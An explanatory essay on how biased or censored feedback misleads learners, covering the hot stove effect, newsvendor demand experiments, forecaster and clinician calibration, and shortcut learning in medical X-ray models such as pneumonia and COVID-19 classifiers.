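The waiter's treatment makes a worthless cue look valid, as the typhoid physician's did. Treatment can also make a valid cue look worthless. Suppose that without special care, 30% of patients with a certain sign would die, compared with 10% of patients without it. Doctors who know this give the first group intensive care, which brings their death rate down to 10%. Someone who studies the hospital's records will find that the sign makes no difference, and may recommend that the hospital stop treating those patients as urgent. (A computer model of pneumonia risk went wrong in a similar way.)

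### The hot stove effect

In the hiring example, the employer rejects applicants before she knows anything about how they work. A person can also cut off her own feedback because of what she has already learned. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. According to Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, the name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one.

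In an invented example, a risky option gives +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it averages zero. A learner can also do nothing and get zero. She keeps choosing the risky option until her average result falls below zero, then never chooses it again. Five results can occur in 32 possible sequences, so the example has 32 learners, one for each sequence.

| What the learner does | Learners | Average result she has seen |
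|---|---|---|
| Drops the option after trial 1 | 16 | −1.00 |
| Drops it after trial 3 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Drops it after trial 5 | 2 | −0.20 |
| Still chooses it | 10 | 0.44 (from 0.20 to 1.00) |

Half of the learners have dropped the option after one trial, 5/8 after three, 11/16 after five and 92% after 100. In the long run all of them drop it, although its true value is zero. After five trials, their estimates of that value average about −0.42. The results themselves are unbiased. Of 32 learners, the 22 who have quit by then have lost 1 each and the other ten have gained 22 between them, so their pooled payoffs add up to zero. The error comes from the timing, because each learner stops when her experience looks worst.

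Learners also drop options that are worth keeping. Suppose the option pays +1 with a 60% chance, so that it gains 0.2 per trial on average. Let *d* be the chance that a learner ever drops it. She drops it at once if the first result is −1, which happens 40% of the time. Otherwise she is one point ahead and must fall two points to quit. Her chance of ever falling by one point is *d*, so her chance of falling by two is *d*². Therefore

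*d* = 0.4 + 0.6*d*²

The applicable solution is *d* = 2/3, so two learners in three eventually give up on a good option. By contrast, a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake.

Denrell and March used this asymmetry to offer another explanation for risk aversion and resistance to change, which researchers usually attribute to the character of a person, an organisation or a culture. The learners in the example don't dislike risk, but they still end up with the safe choice, because doing nothing always gives the same result and so never has an unlucky start. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who abandon a new process because it went badly at first. If each trial is expensive, even someone who knows about the hot stove effect may do better to give up after a few losses than to keep trying for a more accurate opinion.

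Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose a disliked option less often but don't drop it completely. Suppose a learner tries the fair option once, then tries it nine more times if she won and once more if she lost. After a win, the nine later results dilute her lucky start, and her estimate will be 0.1 on average. After a loss, only one later result dilutes the unlucky start, so her estimate will be −0.5 on average. Across many such learners, the average estimate is −0.2.

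People may also avoid risky options because they rely on small samples, a simpler explanation that Fujikawa weighs against the hot stove effect. For example, an option that pays 10 one time in ten and loses 1 otherwise is worth choosing, because it gains 0.1 on average. But 59% of people who judge it by five results will not have seen it pay. An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by also showing people what the option would have paid each time they passed it up. That information should remove the hot stove effect, but someone who looks only at the last few results would still undervalue the option.

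### Why impressions of people turn out badly

Jerker Denrell applied the same reasoning to people in his 2005 paper "Why Most People Disapprove of Me". We usually avoid people we dislike, so we rarely find out when we are wrong about them.

The table above can also describe people's opinions of a man who is as likely to be pleasant as unpleasant each time somebody meets him. If 32 acquaintances each avoid him once he has been unpleasant to them more often than pleasant, 22 of them think badly of him after five chances to meet. If 32 colleagues share an office with him and have to see him five times whatever they think, only 16 end up with a bad opinion, even though he behaves the same way towards both groups.

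This could make people prefer members of their own group even if they start with no hostility towards outsiders. They can't easily avoid their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so they get over most bad first impressions of them, but they can avoid a stranger for ever. Denrell says that the hot stove effect offers new explanations of discrimination, in-group bias and social influence as well as risk aversion. As an example of social influence, a woman whose best friend likes the man will keep running into him at the friend's house. She gets more chances to revise a bad opinion of him, so the two friends may come to agree about him even if they never discuss him.

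These arguments show that prejudice can grow out of ordinary learning, but not how much of it does, and people also hold strong opinions about groups they have never met. Research on managers fits the theory better, because managers deal with their employees every day. Feiler (2012), in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, cites findings that managers who are too optimistic about their employees' motives tend to be corrected by experience, while managers who are too pessimistic create conditions that make correction difficult. For instance, a manager who checks every piece of work never learns whether her staff would have done it properly without her. Similarly, negotiators notice when they got less than they expected but are less aware that they could have got more.

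### Sales that hide demand

Sometimes a learner sees every case but can't see the full value of some of them. A shopkeeper who stocks 100 newspapers and sells 80 knows that 80 people wanted one. If she sells all 100, she knows only that at least 100 people did. This is called censored feedback, meaning that every value beyond a certain point looks the same.

Feiler, Tong and Larrick (2013), in *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*, studied how well people allow for this. Feiler's dissertation, which gives more detail, describes an experiment with 108 undergraduates who had all taken statistics. They saw a newspaper company's sales for 30 periods, including whether it had sold out, and estimated average demand after each period. The true average was 575, but the students knew only that it lay between 400 and 800. They did know the standard deviation, which was 100.

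| Average stock | Periods in which the company should sell out | Average estimate (truth: 575) |
|---|---|---|
| 643 | 25% | 567.7 |
| 575 | 50% | 547.6 |
| 507 | 75% | 530.0 |

The students did try to correct for the missing sales. With a stock of 507, sales should average about 493, 82 below the true demand. By the end, the students in this group estimated demand at 33 above the average sales they had seen, correcting for roughly 40% of the gap.

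In this experiment, the experimenters set the stock levels. In the next one, 76 MBA and doctoral students in business set the levels themselves, so their orders determined how much demand they could see. They bought newspapers for $1, sold them for $2 and threw away the rest. Students who had to learn the average demand from sales alone underestimated it by 27.9 papers and ordered 31.1 too few. For students who also saw how many papers they could have sold, the errors were 4.4 and 7.0, neither significantly different from zero. Students who knew the average from the start ordered about the right number whether or not they could see the missed sales.

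The bias can also make people too cautious. In a fishing game, participants made 25 trips to a pond that always started with the same unknown number of fish, one of them blue. Each catch was a gain, but catching the blue fish ended the trip. Participants who went home early never found out how many more fish they could have caught. Feiler and colleagues report that people became too averse to risk. Feiler also argues that managers underestimate their best employees the most. If everyone gets the same amount of work, weak employees reveal their limits when they fail to finish, while strong employees show only that they can do at least that much.

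*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines decisions outside the laboratory, where real money might make people more careful. At three stores of an upmarket European chain, a computer system proposes orders for packaged meat and ready-made meals, and employees can change them. Employees reduced orders more often for products that had recently sold out, although one would expect them to order more. They reduced 20.7% of the proposed orders for products that had sold out in the past week, compared with 14.6% for other products, and increased only 3.5%, compared with 6.1%.

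Another possible explanation is that a proposal after a stockout may look large next to recent orders, because systems like this one usually estimate lost sales and add them to their forecasts. The study finds that employees do cut proposals that look large next to recent orders, and that this predicts their cuts better than a recent stockout does. But the stockout still makes a difference when the analysis includes both. Cuts after a stockout also raised the risk of another stockout more than other cuts did. They should have done little harm if employees were mainly acting on something the system didn't know, such as that customers were losing interest in a product.

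### Confidence without correction

In all of these examples, the person's mistakes are less visible than her successes. The employer makes as many wrong decisions as right ones, but she sees 35 successes and 15 failures, or 45 and 5 with mentoring. We should expect her to become more confident, since her record is good and she has no reason to think that coin flips could have matched it.

More experience makes this worse, as it did for the manager whose supervisors gave polite ratings. After 5,000 hires, the employer knows almost exactly how well her hires do but has still learned nothing about the test. Suppose the waiter becomes more confident after his first good evenings and gives well-dressed customers even more attention. If the share of good tips then rises to 90% among them and falls to 30% among the others, his own confidence has strengthened the evidence for his belief.

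In the hot stove effect, by contrast, a learner who quits after one loss has very little evidence and gathers no more, so nothing can correct her if she is wrong. Over time, more learners have a run of bad luck and quit. Larrick and Feiler describe people who drive home by their usual route for years, gaining plenty of experience of it but never learning how long any other route would take.

In the two experiments on estimating demand, the students' estimates got neither better nor worse over the 30 periods. Censored demand could have made the error keep growing, because low estimates lead to low orders, which sell out more often and hide more of the demand. The students knew when they had sold out, which probably kept the error from growing but didn't eliminate it.

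### Is the sample or the person at fault?

Many psychologists now explain biases by the samples people see, whereas earlier researchers often attributed these errors to faulty reasoning. On one version of the newer view, people are naive intuitive statisticians, who process what they observe quite well but assume that it is representative. Feiler distinguishes three sources of unrepresentative samples: people look for evidence in a one-sided way, other people select it for them (as when mutual fund companies advertise only their best funds), or the situation hides part of it.

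If the sample is at fault, people should judge well once they can see what was missing, and the business students did judge well when they could see the true demand. But in the experiment with undergraduates, the students who faced moderate or heavy censoring did not come close to the right answer, even though a standard formula for censored data did with the same sales figures. Those students had the information they needed but did not use it fully. The employer with the pass–fail test does not have enough information, because she cannot use any formula to work out from her records how the rejected applicants would have done.

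Correcting the sample does not always correct the judgment either. In the experiments on causal illusions, people saw every patient, treated and untreated, and many still believed in a useless drug. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for both seeking evidence that suits a belief and interpreting evidence to suit it, and a fair sample prevents only the first. Hogarth and colleagues make a similar point about illusory correlation, which can come from filtered experience, as with the charming applicants, or from what people already believe, as in Loren and Jean Chapman's research in the 1960s. The Chapmans' participants saw patients' responses to inkblots alongside the patients' symptoms, and reported the connections they expected even when the material contained none.

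The sampling account explains some biases well and others hardly at all, and sometimes the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports simulations and an experiment in which something like the hot stove effect arose because people noticed only some features of what they saw. Suppose spotted brown mushrooms make a woman ill and plain brown ones are delicious. If she notices only the colour, she learns that brown mushrooms make her ill about half the time, and stops eating them. She may still walk past both kinds every day, but once she has given up brown mushrooms she has no reason to look at the spots.

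## Which professionals' intuitions can be trusted?

If intuitions depend on the environment as much as Hogarth thought, people who get good feedback at work should be more accurate than people who don't. Weather forecasters are among the most accurate professionals researchers have measured.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as she says they will. For example, it should rain on 90% of the days when she gives a 90% chance of rain. But according to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

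Murphy and Winkler (1977) report in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. In one set of more than 16,800 rain forecasts for the period just ahead, part of a nationwide collection by the US Weather Bureau in 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of only three percentage points. In 1951, by contrast, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City mostly overstated the chance of rain, perhaps because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. Murphy thought that forecasters had improved partly because they had gained experience with probabilities.

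Calibration is only part of accuracy, though. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster says 30% every day. A second says 90% on 20 days, of which 18 are rainy, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are rainy. A third makes the same distinctions as the second but rounds her forecasts to 100% and 0%. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Lower scores are better. Murphy showed how to split the score into parts:

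Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains. If it rains on 30% of days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often it actually rains at each one. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
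|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 15% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The third forecaster is overconfident but still far more useful than the first, who is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella today. Real weather forecasters do well on more than calibration. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, 1997) found that their temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate and that the forecasters agreed closely with each other.

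Bridge players also get quick, clear feedback. In each deal, one player commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and everyone finds out within minutes whether she "made the contract". Larrick and Feiler report that in a 1987 study by Gideon Keren, experienced players were almost perfectly calibrated when they estimated the chance that a contract would be made.

In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) repeated Keren's task at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw, where 190 players made 2,318 predictions. Contracts that players thought were certain or almost certain to succeed did so only about 75% of the time, while those they thought were impossible or very unlikely still succeeded about 40% of the time. Offering prizes for accuracy at two of the tournaments made no difference.

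The amateurs got the same feedback from each deal as experts do, so prompt and accurate feedback wasn't enough. They may have played too little. It may also matter that bridge players rarely put a number on their chances. They find out whether the contract succeeded, but not whether "80%" was a good estimate, whereas a weather forecaster announces a number and can compare it with her record.

Keeping track of outcomes matters for a mathematical reason too. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that someone who knows all the earlier outcomes whenever she makes a forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a sign of disease is reliable. If it is, 90% of patients with the sign have the disease, and if it isn't, 40% do. She should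 give each patient a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, which is 80%. But out of 1,000 patients with the sign, about 900 or about 400 will have the disease, not 800. She will keep saying 80% unless she hears the results, which would soon move her to 90% or 40%.

### Clinical psychologists

Clinical psychologists may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed, and their record is much worse. Larrick and Feiler cite Loren and Jean Chapman's 1969 research as early evidence that practising clinicians were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. The clinicians relied on the same plausible but invalid signs that students reported in the Chapmans' inkblot experiments.

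In 1962, Stuart Oskamp asked undergraduates, trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists to judge from 200 personality-test profiles whether each man had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. Half were psychiatric patients, so guessing would give 50% correct. The undergraduates got 70% right without training. Oskamp then taught some of them four simple rules and gave them feedback on their answers, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, matching the best experts. He gave the others feedback on their calibration instead, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, closer to their accuracy, which stayed at 68%.

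Comparing professionals with a statistical formula is a tougher test. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate than the clinicians in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Kahneman and Klein point out that clinicians who are less accurate than a formula may still be better than novices.

Part of the formula's advantage is that it gives the same answer every time. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the imitation was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Psychologists in the tradition of Egon Brunswik explain this with an equation. Leaving out anything that a simple formula can't capture, a person's accuracy is roughly

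predictability × match × consistency

Predictability is how well the best formula could predict the outcome from the available cues. Match is how closely a person's weighting of the cues resembles that formula's, and consistency is how reliably she sticks to her weighting. If the three are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, her judgments will correlate about 0.38 with the outcome, which is their product. A formula that imitates her is perfectly consistent, so it will reach 0.54. But if predictability is only 0.1, nobody can do better than 0.1 with those cues.

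### Political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as an increase, a decrease or little change. The experts were hardly more accurate in their own fields than experts from other fields who followed the news, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat both groups. The experts did do better than undergraduates.

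Kahneman and Klein conclude from this research that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They ask readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, but nobody could say how.

Forecasters have since shown more skill in tournaments. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events. The questions had clear deadlines, mostly within a year, and the organisers scored every answer. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, and he and Dan Gardner describe the results in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. They called the best 2% of each year's forecasters "superforecasters", and about 70% stayed in the top group the following year. If their success had been luck,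 we would expect only about 2% to stay.

Some of this continued success may be a treatment effect. The organisers put superforecasters in teams, which can improve accuracy, much as the employer's mentors improved the work of the people she hired. But people can also learn some of the skill, since a tutorial of about an hour made forecasters roughly 10% more accurate.

People can therefore learn to forecast many political events up to a year ahead. This may well not be true of events far ahead, since Tetlock's earlier experts did little better than chance at predicting five years out. The tournaments don't show that anyone should trust political intuitions, because good forecasters often worked deliberately, looking up how often similar events had happened and revising their estimates as news came in. Scoring can also identify skilled forecasters without being what made them skilled.

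### Why confidence doesn't help

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each one and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

An intuition doesn't come with any sign of its source. Someone may have recognised a pattern from hundreds of earlier cases, or she may have unknowingly answered an easier question. Kahneman and Klein say that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. An employer may feel very sure about an applicant after three people praise him, even if all three are repeating what the same manager told them.

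Weather forecasters' confidence can be informative, since it rains more often when they are more confident of rain. But other people can't tell this from a forecaster's feeling of certainty alone. They can rely on that confidence because someone has compared it with the weather many times.

### Skilled at one task and not the next

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which researchers had found real expertise, including livestock judges, test pilots and accountants. He also listed professions with poor performance, such as stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

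Kahneman and Klein believe that in most professions, people have real skill at some of their tasks but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Larrick and Feiler's example is a financial analyst, who can estimate what a company's stock is worth from its earnings but can't reliably predict whether the price will rise. Similarly, sports experts can estimate the likely margin of a football game but can't consistently say which team will beat that estimate.

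Success at one task can make people overconfident about another. A psychotherapist sees how patients react to her remarks and may become good at predicting those reactions. She may feel equally sure when she predicts how a patient will be doing in five years, although she rarely hears what became of earlier patients. Kahneman has mostly studied people who make this mistake, while Klein has more often studied people such as engineers and logistics specialists, who tend to refuse questions outside their field. Kahneman and Klein suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for errors teach people where their expertise ends.

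### Is firefighting kind or wicked?

Kahneman and Klein count firefighting as an environment with fairly valid cues, and warfare as uncertain but highly valid. In *Expertise*, an essay on the Brains blog, the philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson instead gives firefighting and military command as examples of wicked learning environments, where feedback is late or is a poor guide to a person's competence. If careful writers can put the same profession in opposite categories, the categories may not be much use.

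Kahneman and Klein disagree with Watson less than it seems, because they are classifying different things. Kahneman and Klein ask whether there are signs that a building is about to collapse, while Watson asks whether firefighters can learn from what happens. A fire could easily provide valid cues but give firefighters poor feedback.

How far a firefighter's intuition can be trusted depends on which judgment she is making. A commander who expects a floor to collapse soon finds out whether it does. But if she decides to fight a fire from outside, she never sees whether going in would have saved the house. Her experience with one type of fire may also not apply to another. Ordinary fires would not have taught crews what to expect in a skyscraper fire that Kahneman and Klein mention, in which the steel had unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

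As with medicine, the labels "kind" and "wicked" therefore fit a task and its feedback better than a whole profession. Commoncog also distinguishes wicked environments from ill-structured work, in which the same concept looks very different from one case to the next. "Competitive advantage" means one thing for a supermarket and another for a drug company, whereas a quadratic equation works the same way every time. People can get good or bad feedback on both ill-structured and well-structured work.

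| | She finds out how each case turned out | She doesn't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Well-structured | A student solves equations and her teacher marks them | A student solves equations and never gets them back |
| Ill-structured | An engineer estimates how long each software project will take and records when it is finished | An engineer makes the same estimates but always moves to another team before the work is finished |

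The engineer who records her results will probably learn more slowly than the student with marked homework, because each project differs from the last in many ways. But her records don't mislead her, so her environment isn't wicked. Watson's own example of internal medicine shows why people confuse ill-structured work with wicked environments. The work is ill-structured because patients respond differently to the same drug and often have several illnesses at once. Whether a doctor's environment is also wicked depends on what she finds out about her patients afterwards.

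### Is the explanation circular?

Kahneman and Klein infer from the experts' consistent failure that long-term political events are unpredictable. If they then use that unpredictability to explain the failure, they are arguing in a circle. The inference is also risky, because experts can fail at a predictable task if nobody scores their answers. Their argument about stocks doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how markets set prices and could have been made without knowing how well any trader had done.

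Dividing professions into tasks can make the circularity worse. If a firefighter makes a bad judgment, a defender of the theory can always say that this task was wicked. To avoid this, someone has to rate the task as kind or wicked before finding out how well people do it.

A researcher can estimate how predictable outcomes are by testing how well a formula predicts them from the cues in past cases, without asking any expert for a judgment. However, she can include only the cues she knows about. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who noticed dangerous infections in premature babies before blood tests confirmed them. When researchers interviewed the nurses about particular cases, they uncovered some cues that weren't in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A formula based on the textbooks would have made these infections look less predictable than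 they were.

A researcher can also rate feedback in advance by counting how many judgments a person hears back about and measuring how long this takes and how often the person's own actions change the outcome. Hogarth's checklist for deciding whether to trust a hunch covers much the same things. An emergency physician's feedback, for instance, would get a low rating whether or not her diagnoses were right.

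Accuracy also needs an independent measure, which firefighting often lacks. Kahneman and Klein explain that researchers who study experts at work usually identify the best ones by asking their colleagues. A colleague may say that a fire would have spread less if someone else had been in charge, but nobody saw that happen. The nurses' interviews have a similar weakness, because they show which cues the nurses used but not how often they raised a false alarm. The evidence for skilled intuition is therefore weaker in these jobs than in weather forecasting.

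A good test would rate the feedback for many tasks, including several within each profession, before measuring how accurate people are at them. Such tests seem to be rare. The Warsaw tournaments come close for a single task, since anyone rating bridge in advance would have rated its feedback highly, yet the players were poorly calibrated. Shanteau's lists can't provide such a test because he already knew which professions had done well when he looked for what they had in common.

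## How do trained models pick up spurious patterns?

Engineers can often inspect all the data that went into an AI model, whereas nobody can list everything a firefighter has learned from. Many models learn from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays that each come with a diagnosis. The training data are then the learning setting, and the hospital where doctors use the model is the target setting. Researchers call it a shortcut when a trained model relies on a spurious pattern instead of the one they wanted it to learn.

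### Training as error reduction

An image model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an X-ray into a probability of illness. During training, a program compares that probability with the diagnosis and computes a penalty. The usual one, cross-entropy, is

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A model that assigned the correct answer a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11. At 50% the penalty is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. The program then changes each parameter slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. In the simplest networks, each correction is proportional to the difference between the diagnosis and the prediction, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

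The average error covers only the training data, and it depends only on how well the model predicts the labels. A model trained on medical scans can lower it by using signs of disease, the patient's age or the make of the scanner.

### The scanner and the lung sign

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Staff mostly use a portable scanner for patients who have pneumonia and a fixed one for everyone else, so the type of scanner matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. A cloudy patch in the lungs matches it in 85% of cases. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the type of scanner and the cloudy patch are unrelated.

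The best predictor weights each cue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. The scanner's weight is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the lung sign's is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. For a patient with clear lungs who was imaged on the portable scanner, the total is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21 in favour of pneumonia, a probability of 77%. The model's diagnosis matches the scanner cue whenever the two cues disagree, so it makes the same diagnoses as it would if it ignored the lungs.

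A second hospital then starts using the model. This hospital also has both scanners, but its staff use whichever is free, so the scanner matches the diagnosis only half the time.

| Which cue is right | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,075 | 4,250 |
| Only the scanner | 1,425 | 750 |
| Only the lung sign | 425 | 4,250 |
| Neither | 75 | 750 |

The model is right exactly when the scanner cue is right, so its accuracy falls from 95% at the first hospital to 50% at the second. The lung sign alone would have been right 85% of the time at both. Training leads the model away from relying on that sign alone because the sign's average penalty at the first hospital would have been 0.42, compared with 0.14 for the two cues together. At the second hospital, the model's average penalty is 1.00, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every patient a 50% chance, because it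 is often confident when it is wrong.

Training on a million X-rays from the first hospital would produce the same weights. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also notes that additional data do not necessarily reduce shortcut learning in real X-ray models. Nothing could predict the first hospital's diagnoses better from these two cues, so the model has made no mistake by the standard of its training. Hogarth and colleagues would attribute the error to the structure of the task.

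### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem in real data. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana, so where an X-ray came from was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

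The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. They trained one model on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH and tested it on images left out of training.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed together | 0.931 |
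| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the mixed images than on either hospital's images separately. Telling the hospitals apart helps only when the test contains both, and ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

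The researchers then checked whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on images from both hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from both hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the model used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. It is less certain how much this hurt the model's performance elsewhere, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

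In the original data, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. The model trained only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.756 there and the one trained only on NIH data scored 0.725, though these differences could be due to chance. Combining the hospitals made the model look much better than it was, but it may not have made the model worse for patients in Indiana.

### COVID-19 from a marker in the corner

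Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek, who studied these models, calls this worst-case confounding in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). In the invented example, this would be like the scanner matching the diagnosis every time. Its log-odds would then be infinite, and no evidence from the lungs could outweigh it.

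DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models to detect COVID-19 in radiographs, using positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset entirely from images taken in one region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. On images from the other dataset, their AUC was only 0.70 to 0.76, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more.

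Even an AUC of 0.70 can overstate how well a model diagnoses. In the scanner example, the AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.68 at the second hospital, although the model's diagnoses there are no better than chance.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't explain it. Some patients in the Spanish data had tested positive without any visible signs in their lungs, which would make the task harder. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted such signs.

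The researchers changed the images to find out what the models were using. In one test, they swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image. For the positive image it fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the marker was not the only thing the model relied on. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the estimate, because the positive images tended to show them there.

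Some shortcuts can work in both datasets. For example, a network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, and this will improve its predictions if more men than women have the disease in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such shortcuts.

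These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Better data can prevent at least some of the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports a model with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets, even though the patients and scanner makes differed. This is far below 0.99, but doctors at a new hospital could expect a similar AUC.

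### Asthma as protection against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of the systems produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

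The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This is a treatment effect, like the waiter's better service to well-dressed customers. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatics the treatment that kept them alive.

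Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue a visible weight. But the project's members decided that the networks were too risky for real patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma.

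Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a newer type of model that shows the effect of each cue as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), but asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, and the researchers suspect that patients with these conditions, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care.

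Testing the model at another hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma rule. If every hospital sends asthmatics to intensive care, the rule predicts deaths correctly at all of them and fails only when someone acts on it. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat these with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It could then do well at many hospitals and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis because they haven't been treated yet.

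### Why networks favour simple features

The model in the invented example relies on the scanner because it is the more accurate cue. But networks also tend to rely on the simpler of two equally accurate cues. Shah and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could classify the images perfectly from either half.

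After training, the researchers scrambled one half of each image at a time, so that it no longer predicted the answer. The networks kept a perfect AUC of 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled, but fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing, when the digits were. They had learned nothing useful from the photographs, although the cars and trucks in them predicted the answer just as well as the digits did. The result was similar for several types of network and on other datasets.

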